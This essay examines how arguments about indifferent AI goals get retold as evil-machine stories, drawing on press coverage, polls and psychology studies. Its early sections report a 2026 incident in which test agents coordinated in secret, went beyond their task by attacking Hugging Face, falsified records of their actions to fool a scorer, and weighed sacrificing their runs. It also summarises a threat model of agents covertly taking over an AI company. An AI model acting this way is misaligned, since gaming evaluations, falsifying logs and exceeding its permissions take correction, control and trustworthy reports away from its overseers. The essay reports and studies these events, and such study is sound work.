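In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Roughly 700 of those went beyond the scope of their tasks by joining an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

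*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest independent account of the agents' reasons. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. The researchers traced the attack to an effort to cheat on the test.

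Many of the tasks couldn't be done with the flaw that the agent was supposed to use. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task anyway. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check their method and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find clues on Hugging Face.

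The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
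| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it classified about 60% as wanting to understand the scorer and roughly 30% as wanting solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications closely, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, the list has no entry for hostility to Hugging Face, OpenAI or people in general, and the agents used Hugging Face as a means to a passing grade.

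This looks a lot like the indifferent-goal argument, including the interest in infrastructure, which is an instrumental goal. The agents' plans hardly involved humans. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, but none that tried.

In other respects the agents were unlike Russell's coffee robot. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. One hesitated because it still had a large budget left, then concluded "Sacrifice rational." Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Ethical worries rarely stopped the agents, but a system that cared only about its score would not have had them. So a faithful news report of METR's findings would tell a somewhat different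 story from Bostrom's.

Inner life is the hardest point to code here. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on did not include whether the agents were conscious, but the agents wrote in emotional language. One reacted to finding the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and another ran what it called an "emotional check" before risking its task. Language models learn from human writing and can produce such phrases whether or not they feel anything. A reporter who quotes these phrases is quoting the record, and changes the point only by presenting the feelings as the reason for the attack.

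### How far the agents earned the word "rogue"

The press's favorite word for the agents was "rogue," which isn't obviously a mistake. The word need not imply malice, since a rogue trader may have no wish to harm the bank. If it means knowingly exceeding one's permissions, it fits the agents. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw. Many of them acknowledged in writing that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and one gave its reason for continuing anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

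They also coordinated on a large scale, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files during the week the investigators studied. A single agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents practiced deception too. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that an agent had falsified. All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and reasoning about how to deceive people was rare and weak. The strongest examples of such reasoning involved the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents gave to malicious material they had submitted to Hugging Face.

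"Rogue" fits this conduct, but it also fits a robot that has turned on its masters, and readers can't tell from a headline which is meant.

The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), a digest of other outlets' coverage dated 4 August, has the full headline "Rogue AI: Have we lost control?" above the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". The line probably means only that the technology did something its owners hadn't intended, as when people say the same of a faulty shopping trolley. Read literally, though, it adds the claim that the technology has a mind. The fair code is "unclear", because the wording allows both readings and some readers may take it literally.

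The text under these display lines is calmer and less suggestive, as it was in Hot Air's 2014 story about the chess robot. The article includes The Economist's remark that the affair sounded like a science fiction film, which is an allusion and is coded as silent. It also includes an argument by David Berlind of ZDNET that keeps the original motive: the AI was doing "exactly what it was designed to do", since it had a directive to achieve its goal "no matter what".

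Another digest with the same main title, The Week's *Rogue AI*, drew mostly on British papers and asked whether the attack was a step closer to doomsday. It reported Jamie Bartlett's objection in The Observer that media outlets were describing the AI as going rogue when the models had single-mindedly performed the task they had been given. In his view, they had reasoned that cheating was the most effective strategy. Bartlett explained the indifferent motive to newspaper readers in a few lines, which is some evidence that the argument is simple enough for the press to repeat.

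If anything, Berlind and Bartlett made the agents sound too obedient. The agents' instructions told them which method to use and warned that any other would fail, but they went to enormous trouble to get around this in pursuit of the score that was supposed to show they had done the task. "Performed the task they'd been given" gets the motive roughly right but leaves out the rule-breaking, an error the coding table has no column for.

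Both digests appeared before METR's report, so neither can have distorted it. According to the British digest, the models went to Hugging Face because they knew they would find the answers there. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had believed the same until she saw the evidence. The digest's explanation was out of date, but the motive it gave was no more malicious than the one in the later account.

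After METR's report came out, commentators began describing the agents as a society rather than as rebels. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, collected examples he considered hysterical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, saw "a whole emergent AI society", and a widely cited blog post described agents founding several civilizations. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that the agents had "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack".

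Lieu's version is closer to the transcripts than Higgins allows. One agent did become a leading coordinator, though according to METR it took over from a predecessor and wasn't elected. Agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and one message asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". But these volunteers were mostly trying to learn about the scorer or to replace the programs they had to break into. The word "kamikaze" implies that they had an enemy, but not that they hated anyone or had any particular reason to attack.

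Greenblatt's own summary shows what a short, careful retelling can preserve. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarized the findings in a series of social media posts. Greenblatt lists learning about the scorer as the most common reason for joining and writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The posts omit the agents' ethical hesitation and the warning that nobody had closely checked the classification of motives.

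| Retelling | Motive | Inner life | Relation to the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET and BBC headlines, as Popular Science describes them | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Chorost in Slate, quoted by Conn | Disputed | Changed, as an objection | Silent |
| The Week, 4 August, headline and line below | Silent | Unclear | Unclear |
| Berlind, quoted by The Week | Kept | Silent | Kept, but too obedient |
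| Bartlett, reported by The Week | Kept | Silent | Kept, but too obedient |
| Lieu, quoted by Higgins | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Greenblatt | Kept | Silent | Silent |

Nobody in the table says that an AI hated people. The cases are hand-picked, so they cannot show how common any version was. But Popular Science, Conn and Higgins were all looking for bad examples, and they should have found some outright evil-machine stories if these had been common in coverage of the letter and the attack. They mostly found alarmed coverage that stated no motive for the AI. Headline writers need to attract readers, so even a lurid headline is poor evidence of what its writer thought the AI wanted.

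### Alarm and deflation after the METR report

Cotra's conclusion was more frightening. In a personal essay after the report came out, she compared the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved one agent editing a test or looking at an answer file. She wrote that the attack felt more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover, by a route that starts with agents taking over an AI company. She expected that within about six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company. The operation could then draw in newer, more capable models as the company handed over more of its work.

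Cotra is concerned about scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, none of which requires hatred or consciousness. Part of her worry is that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. She thinks they could have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. She describes the same motive that METR reported. However, her "halfway" is an impression, not a measurement, and nobody has observed several of the steps between cheating on a test and controlling a company.

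Higgins, a journalist, thinks commentators uncritically accepted the industry's account of how powerful its products are. He says OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server. He rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking". He also correctly notes that METR could not investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and that OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered.

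His account conflicts with METR's on an important point. He says the agents were coordinating as they had been told to, whereas Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI meant to keep them apart and that the message board was unsanctioned. The agents' training might help reconcile the two accounts. One researcher noted that it had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they coordinated so readily, though investigating that was outside the agreed scope. But training agents to collaborate in some cases is different from telling them to use this message board, let alone to attack Hugging Face.

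Like Pinker in 2014, Higgins rejects the idea that agents have an independent will and is reassured by the thought that they logically pursue their task. But that is the danger described in the indifferent-goal argument. Higgins and Cotra could both accept METR's finding about motive and still disagree about what more capable agents would do in other circumstances. METR's report can't settle that, because the investigators had agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse elsewhere.

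There is also some reason to doubt the finding about motive. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read and summarize them. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent had submitted malicious code under an innocuous description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a follow-up review by another copy suggested that the concern might be overstated. This stage of the retelling seems to have made the agents look more innocent, and the investigators warn that their anecdotes may therefore be too charitable.

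### Caution in the news, region by region

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) uses a larger sample of journalism but answers a slightly different question. Piper and Pearman collected articles from January 2022 to September 2024 by twelve English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used a language model to select the 8,924 that were really about AI. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles, 1,000 from each region, that their search had caught but that were about something else.

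GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote the moral of each story in one sentence and reduced it to a few keywords. Human raters checked the keywords for 100 articles and judged GPT-4o's at least moderately relevant 96% of the time and Gemini's 82%. The two models' overall keyword rankings showed only low to moderate agreement.

North American stories about AI tended to emphasize skepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while stories from the other regions put more emphasis on development, prosperity and cooperation. The North American papers were also more negative in general. The estimated chance that an AI story was negative was 33.1% in North America, compared with 12.8 to 14.7% in the other regions. For stories on other subjects, it was 40.8%, compared with 14.9 to 24.5%. North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but this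 gap shrank to 5.0 points after adjustment for sentiment.

Piper and Pearman conclude that most of the caution is part of a broader habit of negative reporting. In attraction theory, this habit would be a local factor, and the comparison articles provide evidence of it from outside AI coverage.

The adjustment is less convincing than the comparison. The sentiment questions in the appendix ask how a story portrays AI, not how gloomy it is overall. If the researchers used that wording throughout, they controlled for something very close to what they wanted to explain, since a story that portrays AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral. Controlling for it would remove much of the gap almost automatically.

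A story about AI can have a cautionary moral without an evil machine. The study's keywords for caution include privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, which people demand of companies and governments. Greed and exploitation are also among the keywords, but the keywords don't show who is greedy or exploitative, and in most business coverage that seems more likely to be a company than an algorithm. Piper and Pearman did not code for malice, consciousness or revolt. Their work suggests that a North American editor is more likely to print a worrying story about AI, but it doesn't show what kind of worrying story.

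### What the public says it fears

If the press had persuaded people that evil machines were coming, polls should show it. The largest survey is from Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models and so has an interest in what the public thinks of AI. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried" as worried.

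Job losses were the most common worry, at 64%, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves at 56% and misinformation at 52%. A rogue AI destroying civilization came last, at 27% according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Respondents were more likely to worry about human uses of AI, such as crime, surveillance and terrorism, than about a rogue AI.

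That is evidence against the view that the evil machine dominates public opinion, though people can know a story without worrying about it. The Decoder's caption calls the last-placed fear "the Hollywood scenario", and many respondents may have seen it that way too. Someone who has met the idea of dangerous AI only as a film plot has a good reason to rank it below losing their job. The evil-machine story could therefore be very widespread while worry about it stays low, and the low worry might even result from the story.

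Two polls from September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, found more concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

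The survey questions differ too much to show that the attack caused the rise from 27% to "most." Anthropic's item described the end of civilization, and respondents weighed it against 19 other harms, while harm to people in the CBS survey could mean something much smaller. In all three surveys, human misuse ranked ahead of machines acting alone.

None of these polls shows which of the stories people believe. Someone can fear an AI that acts alone without believing it is evil or conscious, since Russell's coffee robot acts alone and is neither. Even "act on their own to harm people", in CBS's summary, could describe either the AI's goal or only the result of its actions. To find out which story people believe, a pollster would have to ask why an AI might harm anyone, and offer hatred, consciousness, resentment and the pursuit of an unrelated goal as separate answers.

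## Why indifferent harm is read as hostile intent

Much of the coverage of the 2015 open letter and the Hugging Face attack stated no motive for the AI, which left readers to supply one. Psychologists have several theories about why people might assume malice. These theories often fail to distinguish the inference that something is an agent acting on goals from the inference that it means harm. The two inferences need different evidence, and the second matters far more for the evil-machine story.

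### Seeing an agent

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of geometric shapes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a small circle move around and go in and out of a rectangle that opens and closes (*Hypersensitive Agency Detection*, Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how viewers saw a drama of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, and treats AI systems as a modern case of the same tendency.

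Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film readily treated a triangle as an agent when it moved like one. *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* (Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen, 2024) repeats an objection by Radvansky and Zacks that Heider and Simmel designed the animation to convey a story. The film therefore doesn't show that people see agents by default in things that give no sign of having goals.

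The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why this readiness is often sensible. To take what he called the intentional stance is to treat a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, because that is the most effective way to predict what it will do. An opponent of Omohundro's chess robot could predict its moves much better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits. The indifferent-goal argument also relies on the intentional stance. Bostrom uses it to work out his instrumental goals, without assuming that the agent feels anything.

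A bolder proposal is that people detect agents far too often. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that in an ambiguous world it is useful to interpret things as humanlike, and he traced religious belief to this habit. Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, proposed a dedicated mental mechanism, the hypersensitive agency detection device. Its evolutionary rationale is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing to notice a predator does 100 units of harm and running from a harmless rustle does 1. If *p* is the probability that a predator is there, running is the better choice whenever 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 1/101 (about 1%). This is a good reason to run, but it doesn't require believing that a predator is there, since a person can run while thinking the rustle was probably the wind.

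If the mechanism exists to protect people from predators, danger should make it more active. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) tested this in six experiments with 233 participants. Depending on the experiment, participants looked for a moving human figure among distracting points of light, listened for a voice in white noise, or judged whether shapes were moving intentionally. The researchers tried to frighten participants with threatening pictures, horror music or a dark basement in virtual reality.

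None of this increased false detections. The basement made people more anxious, but if anything they heard more imaginary voices in the control condition, a virtual desert. In all the person-detection tasks, participants leaned towards answering that nobody was there, though they still reported an agent in 26.1% of the trials that contained none. Maij and colleagues concluded only that "hypersensitive" seems the wrong word for how people detect agents.

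They also admitted that the threats in their design had nothing to do with the agents people were supposed to detect. To fix this weakness, Szymanek and colleagues sent 199 people into a foggy virtual forest with no one in it and asked them to press a button whenever they perceived a being. Some participants had read that the beings were hostile and others that they were neutral, but both groups were told to expect the same number. Expecting hostile beings did not lead people to detect more of them.

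The evidence is mixed. Two other groups did find more false detections under threat, though they too induced fear separately from the detection task. Szymanek and colleagues are sympathetic to Andersen's rival account, which needs no special mechanism. He argues that people see agents who aren't there when they expect agents and their sensory evidence is poor. In an earlier virtual-reality study by his group, participants who expected more beings reported more of them, which supports his account.

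Agency detection would not explain why listeners imagine an evil machine, even if experiments fully supported it. The AI in the indifferent-goal argument is an agent in the sense that it has a goal, makes plans and overcomes obstacles, so a listener who thinks of an agent has understood the argument. Barrett separated detecting an agent from attributing beliefs and desires to it, and that second step is also correct here as long as the desire is for coffee or digits of pi. The listener goes wrong by replacing that desire with a wish to hurt people.

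### The chairman who did not care

The best-known experiment on this question is about a company chairman rather than a machine. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He just wants as much profit as he can get, so he starts the program, and it harms the environment as predicted. The second story is the same, but with "help" in place of "harm".

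Among those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help thought he had helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When the lieutenant's order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out, only 30% said he moved them out intentionally.

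The chairman is much like the AI in the indifferent-goal argument. Suppose an engineer tells Bostrom's pi calculator that a new power plant would yield more digits but poison a river. The machine foresees the damage, but its only goal is to calculate more digits, so the damage doesn't affect its decision. If people judge it as they judged the chairman, most will say that it poisoned the river intentionally, but far fewer would say that it intentionally cleaned the river if the side effect were good. The chairman professes the same indifference in both stories, so the difference in people's answers must come from the outcome.

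But harming something intentionally is not the same as hating it. The participants had read that the chairman didn't care about the environment, and Knobe did not ask them whether the chairman wanted to damage it. A participant could consistently answer that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, out of pure indifference.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account of intention for AI systems that helps to separate these claims. It counts the effects an agent desires as intended and mere side effects as unintended. The means to a desired effect also count as intended. If a robot has to resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to resist, just as it intends to operate the espresso machine. A looser notion, indirect intent, also includes side effects that are almost certain to follow from what the agent intends.

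The indifferent-goal argument includes harm as a by-product and harm as a means to the goal, and the word "intentionally" fits the second kind better.

| Claim about the AI | Harm as a by-product | Harm as a means | Evil-machine story |
|---|---|---|---|
| It foresaw the harm | True | True | True |
| It harmed people intentionally | Disputed | True | True |
| It wanted people to suffer harm for its own sake | False | False | True |

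A retelling is therefore accurate if it says the coffee robot deliberately injures someone who reaches for the switch. Saying that the pi calculator deliberately poisoned the river stretches the argument, though most of Knobe's participants would probably accept it. Only the last claim makes either machine evil.

### What people mean by "intentionally"

Knobe himself suggested that people may say an agent acted intentionally because they are ready to blame the agent. This reverses the usual order, in which we first establish what someone intended and then decide whether to blame them. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the two experiments gave the agents 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad and only 1.4 for praise when it was good. Those who assigned more blame or praise were also more likely to say that the agent had acted intentionally.

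Uttich and Lombrozo proposed, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports, that when people judge whether an act was intentional, the important factor is whether the agent broke a norm, moral or not. Their account would extend easily to machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding the scope of their task, and anyone who learns this has a reason to call the attack intentional without first deciding how bad it was.

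Others doubt that the answers reveal much about how people think of intention. Adams and Steadman accepted Knobe's finding about ordinary language but worried about what the use of a word can show, and Knobe replied to them in a later paper. One version of the worry is that "no, he didn't harm it intentionally" sounds like an excuse, so people who want to condemn the chairman avoid saying it. McGuire (2014) went further and argued that recent experiments suggest the whole effect is an artifact of the method.

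The basic pattern has held up in many studies. *The Knobe Effect*, an overview of the early research, calls it robust and lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and with people of other ages. But a Persian-language paper, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), tested 416 Iranian university students on sixteen scenarios and did not find the asymmetry in any of them. Although only 26 students read each scenario, a gap as large as Knobe's 59 percentage points should show up even in groups that small. The effect may depend on the population or the particular stories, which is a reason not to treat it as a universal feature of the mind.

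For a study of retelling, it may not matter much whether Adams and Steadman are right, because a word that reflects no belief about the AI's motive can still change the message for the next listener. Someone who says that an AI "deliberately" wiped out a city may mean only to express disapproval, but the listener hears that the AI did it on purpose and may reasonably wonder what it had against the city.

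### Does harm call for a wrongdoer?

Evelyn Rosset proposed a more general bias, in which people judge actions as intentional by default. Maij and colleagues cite her work as evidence for this default. In their own task with moving shapes, people leaned towards seeing intention, but the effect was close to zero.

A general bias toward seeing intent doesn't explain the chairman case very well, because it should have made his help look intentional too, and 77% of participants said that it was not. If the bias shapes only first impressions, and people corrected theirs after reading that he didn't care, it is hard to see why they didn't make the same correction when he caused harm. The bias also doesn't explain why people see malice, since a tendency to see purpose everywhere would lead them to imagine kind machines as readily as cruel ones.

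Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz offered a theory that does predict a difference between harm and help. They argued that people understand immorality as a pair, an agent who intends harm and a victim who suffers it. Someone who sees only the suffering will tend to fill in the intending wrongdoer. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) writes this inference as

*A*<sub>inferred</sub> = *g*(valence(*S*), *A*),

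where *A* is the agent's intentionality and *S* is the suffering. The function *g* gives a higher value when the outcome is bad. Applied to the AI argument, the theory predicts that the worse the catastrophe, the more strongly a listener will feel that somebody must have meant it. Since the argument is about the worst outcomes imaginable, it would be unusually hard to retell without a villain.

The formula barely constrains *g*, so nearly any tendency to see more intention in bad outcomes would fit it. The exposition's evidence for the mechanism is the experiment with the chairman, or a close variant in which he becomes a CEO. That experiment can't distinguish this theory from explanations based on blame or broken norms, because they all predict the same result. The remedy is independent evidence, as it is for the charge that cultural attraction theory is circular.

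Maij and colleagues mention two findings that link bad outcomes to the perception of an agent behind them. People attribute more intention to threatening natural phenomena, such as a volcanic eruption, than to harmless ones, such as a sunset. And in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses, people who got a bad outcome were more likely to believe that the other player was human and not a computer. The second finding does not easily explain stories of evil machines, because it links bad outcomes to belief in a human agent.

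Swiderska and Kuester's *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* contrasts the theory that people see more agency in wrongdoers with dehumanization research suggesting that people deny agency to those who do harm. If the dehumanization research is right, a catastrophe could make the AI that caused it seem less like a villain with a plan and more like a mindless hazard.

An AI also has a developer, an owner and usually a user, and a listener who wants someone to blame can choose any of them instead of the machine. The polls after the Hugging Face attack found more worry about people who use AI to do harm than about AI that acts alone. So the theory could be entirely correct about harm and still predict more stories about greedy companies than about hateful computers.

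### When the agent is an AI

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on groups and robots. *The Group Knobe Effect* found that people's attribution of intentions to groups also depends partly on whether a side effect is good or bad. The conference paper *You Did That on Purpose!* compared a human, an android and a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but looks less like a person than an android does. The effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. The paper suggests that the effect will become more relevant as robots become more human-like.

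If appearance matters that much, the AI in Bostrom's argument should produce a weak effect or none, since it may have no body. A picture of a human-like robot above an accurate article might then strengthen the effect, which would give proponents of the argument a better reason than annoyance to complain about such pictures. But the paper did not test pictures in the press, and other research suggests that appearance is not essential, since the effect also occurs with groups, which have no face.

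*Guilty Artificial Minds*, a preprint (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), comes closer to asking about malice. In the study, 513 American participants read a story about Jarvis, who uses a new fertilizer to grow more potatoes and pollutes the groundwater as a side effect. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can take his own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether the pollution made many people ill or did no harm because of heavy rain.

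Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether Jarvis knew that he would pollute the water and whether he *wanted* to. Their answers were similar whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. When Jarvis knew about the pollution, people were more inclined to say that he wanted it, and an evil-machine story relies on the same inference from foresight to desire. But even then, the average rating for every kind of agent was below the midpoint, so on the whole people disagreed that he wanted it. Jarvis never says in the story that he is indifferent, so participants were free to imagine a hostile motive, but most apparently did not.

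The result is evidence against the idea that people nearly always interpret indifferent harm as malice. Retelling could still produce stories about malice, because even with an average below the midpoint, a minority may have thought that Jarvis wanted to poison people. In the invented example of cultural attraction, a minority like that was enough to make evil machines the most common version.

Stuart and Kneer also found, unexpectedly, that when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company, and less than they blamed the same robot when the rain prevented any harm. One explanation they consider is that real victims prompt people to look for a human who is truly responsible.

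More recent experiments describe AI systems that are closer to current ones. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI to generate money. The AI does so by hacking bank accounts, a method the user never mentioned. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 and the user's at 38. Of their written explanations, 26% referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to the violation of a norm.

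The hacking here is a means to a harmless goal, so people who said that the AI intended it were right. A second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user had ordered the hacking, blame for the AI fell to 47 and blame for the user rose to 87. In another version, the AI chose its own goal, reasoning that money would increase its influence over society, and then decided to hack the banks. Participants blamed this AI, which sought power like the villain of many stories, about as much (73) as the one that was only trying to earn money for its user (74). They seem to have cared mainly about who chose the criminal method, and little about its purpose.

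This appears to conflict with Stuart and Kneer, whose participants blamed the robot less than a human, but the studies made different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado first compared an AI that committed a crime with a user who had made an innocent request. When they swapped the roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even where both had performed the same action. People blame an AI for the means it chooses, but may hold a person more responsible for choosing the same means.

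Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm. Of the 190 whose answers passed a comprehension check, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. One participant gave an AI 65% of the fault for a loss of files because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". This participant was accusing the AI of carelessness, which requires no hostile motive. The study steered participants towards this kind of answer, though, because its cases were accidents and its training taught them to ask whether each party had taken reasonable care.

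The jurors then learned that an AI cannot legally bear fault and had to divide the blame again. One juror had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, this juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned. In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they did not move all of its share to the company. People who blame a machine evidently don't always mean to blame its makers, which is a problem for the suggestion that people looking for a wrongdoer will look past the AI to the company behind it.

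Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants how much the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel. These ratings were at most weakly related to how much participants blamed the AI in the cases. Because the ratings were about familiar chatbots rather than the AI in the cases, this result doesn't prove that blame and perceived minds are unrelated. But it doesn't support the idea that people have to imagine a machine has a rich inner life before they can blame it.

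### From judging a motive to retelling it

All of these studies asked people to judge a story, not to retell it. Participants had to say whether the chairman acted intentionally, but someone retelling the story can leave that question out. Participants could also still see, or had just read, the chairman's statement that he doesn't care. Someone retelling the story from memory might easily drop that statement while keeping the program and the damage. Freire and colleagues suggest that an active verb can encourage readers to see its subject as an intentional agent, and a short retelling such as "the AI destroyed the city" is little more than a subject, an active verb and an object.

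Malice may enter the story in two steps. The first person to retell it leaves out the AI's indifference and says the AI destroyed the city on purpose, and a later person adds hatred to explain why. No experiment has shown this, but a transmission chain like the ones about bloodletting could test it.

Researchers would start some chains with an AI that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goal and others with one that helps them in the same way. They would also run both versions with a human in place of the AI. They would code each retelling separately for whether the agent foresaw the result, brought it about intentionally and wanted it for its own sake. If harmful AIs became hateful but helpful ones did not become kind, the harmfulness of the outcome would be causing the change, as Knobe's results suggest. If retellers gave both AIs motives that matched their effects, a general preference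 for purposeful explanations would better explain the results. If the harmful AI stayed indifferent but retellers added a reckless company, they would be finding a wrongdoer without making the AI evil.

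## Why the machine wakes up in the retelling

Hatred at least answers a question that listeners might ask about a dangerous AI, which is what it has against people. Consciousness is a stranger thing to add. The coffee robot would disable its switch whether or not it felt anything. One explanation for why retellers wake it up anyway has four steps:

1. People think of machines as able to plan but not to feel.
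2. They assume that really wanting something requires feeling.
3. When a machine in a story acts against its orders, they look for something that could have given it wants of its own.
4. Waking up supplies that cause, and gives the plot a moment to turn on.

Psychologists have data on planning, feeling and wanting. The steps about disobedience and plot are mostly conjecture.

### A robot that plans but does not feel

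In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner analyzed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling. Each survey had a single question, such as which character was more able to feel pain.

The 18 mental capacities in the surveys fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and other feelings. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that respondents saw the baby as high in experience and low in agency, and God as the reverse. According to Theriault and Young (2014), people may see a robot as capable of forming complex goals but less capable of feeling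 pain or fear.

That is nearly a description of Bostrom's AI. The ratings of God are even stronger evidence, since most respondents were at least moderately religious and still pictured an immensely powerful agent with little capacity for feeling. People who can do that should also be able to imagine an unfeeling superintelligence.

But experience and agency are less separate than they sound. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%, and Gray and colleagues describe a progression from characters with no mind to adult humans, who have plenty of both. Most things people know that plan well can also feel. A listener who hears that an AI plans brilliantly may therefore assume it has feelings out of habit, without reasoning about what wanting requires. This explanation is also conjecture, but it is simpler than the four steps.

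Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into experience and agency. A survey that asks people to compare characters may show how they tell a frog from a robot without showing how they think about minds in general.

### Does wanting require feeling?

Michael Chorost objected in Slate that an AI without feelings could not want anything. The best place to check whether ordinary people also link wanting to feeling is the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). It gives a "loading" for each capacity on each dimension, which is the correlation between the two across the 13 characters.

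| Capacity, as the survey described it | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger: feeling hungry | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Rage: violent or uncontrolled anger | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Desire: longing or hoping for things | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Consciousness: having experiences and being aware of things | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Planning: making plans and working toward a goal | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control: restraining desires, emotions or impulses | 0.18 | 0.97 |

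The method makes the two dimensions uncorrelated, so squaring a loading gives the share of a capacity's variation that the dimension accounts for. Experience accounts for 58% of the variation in desire and agency for 41%. For planning, the shares are 30% for experience and 67% for agency.

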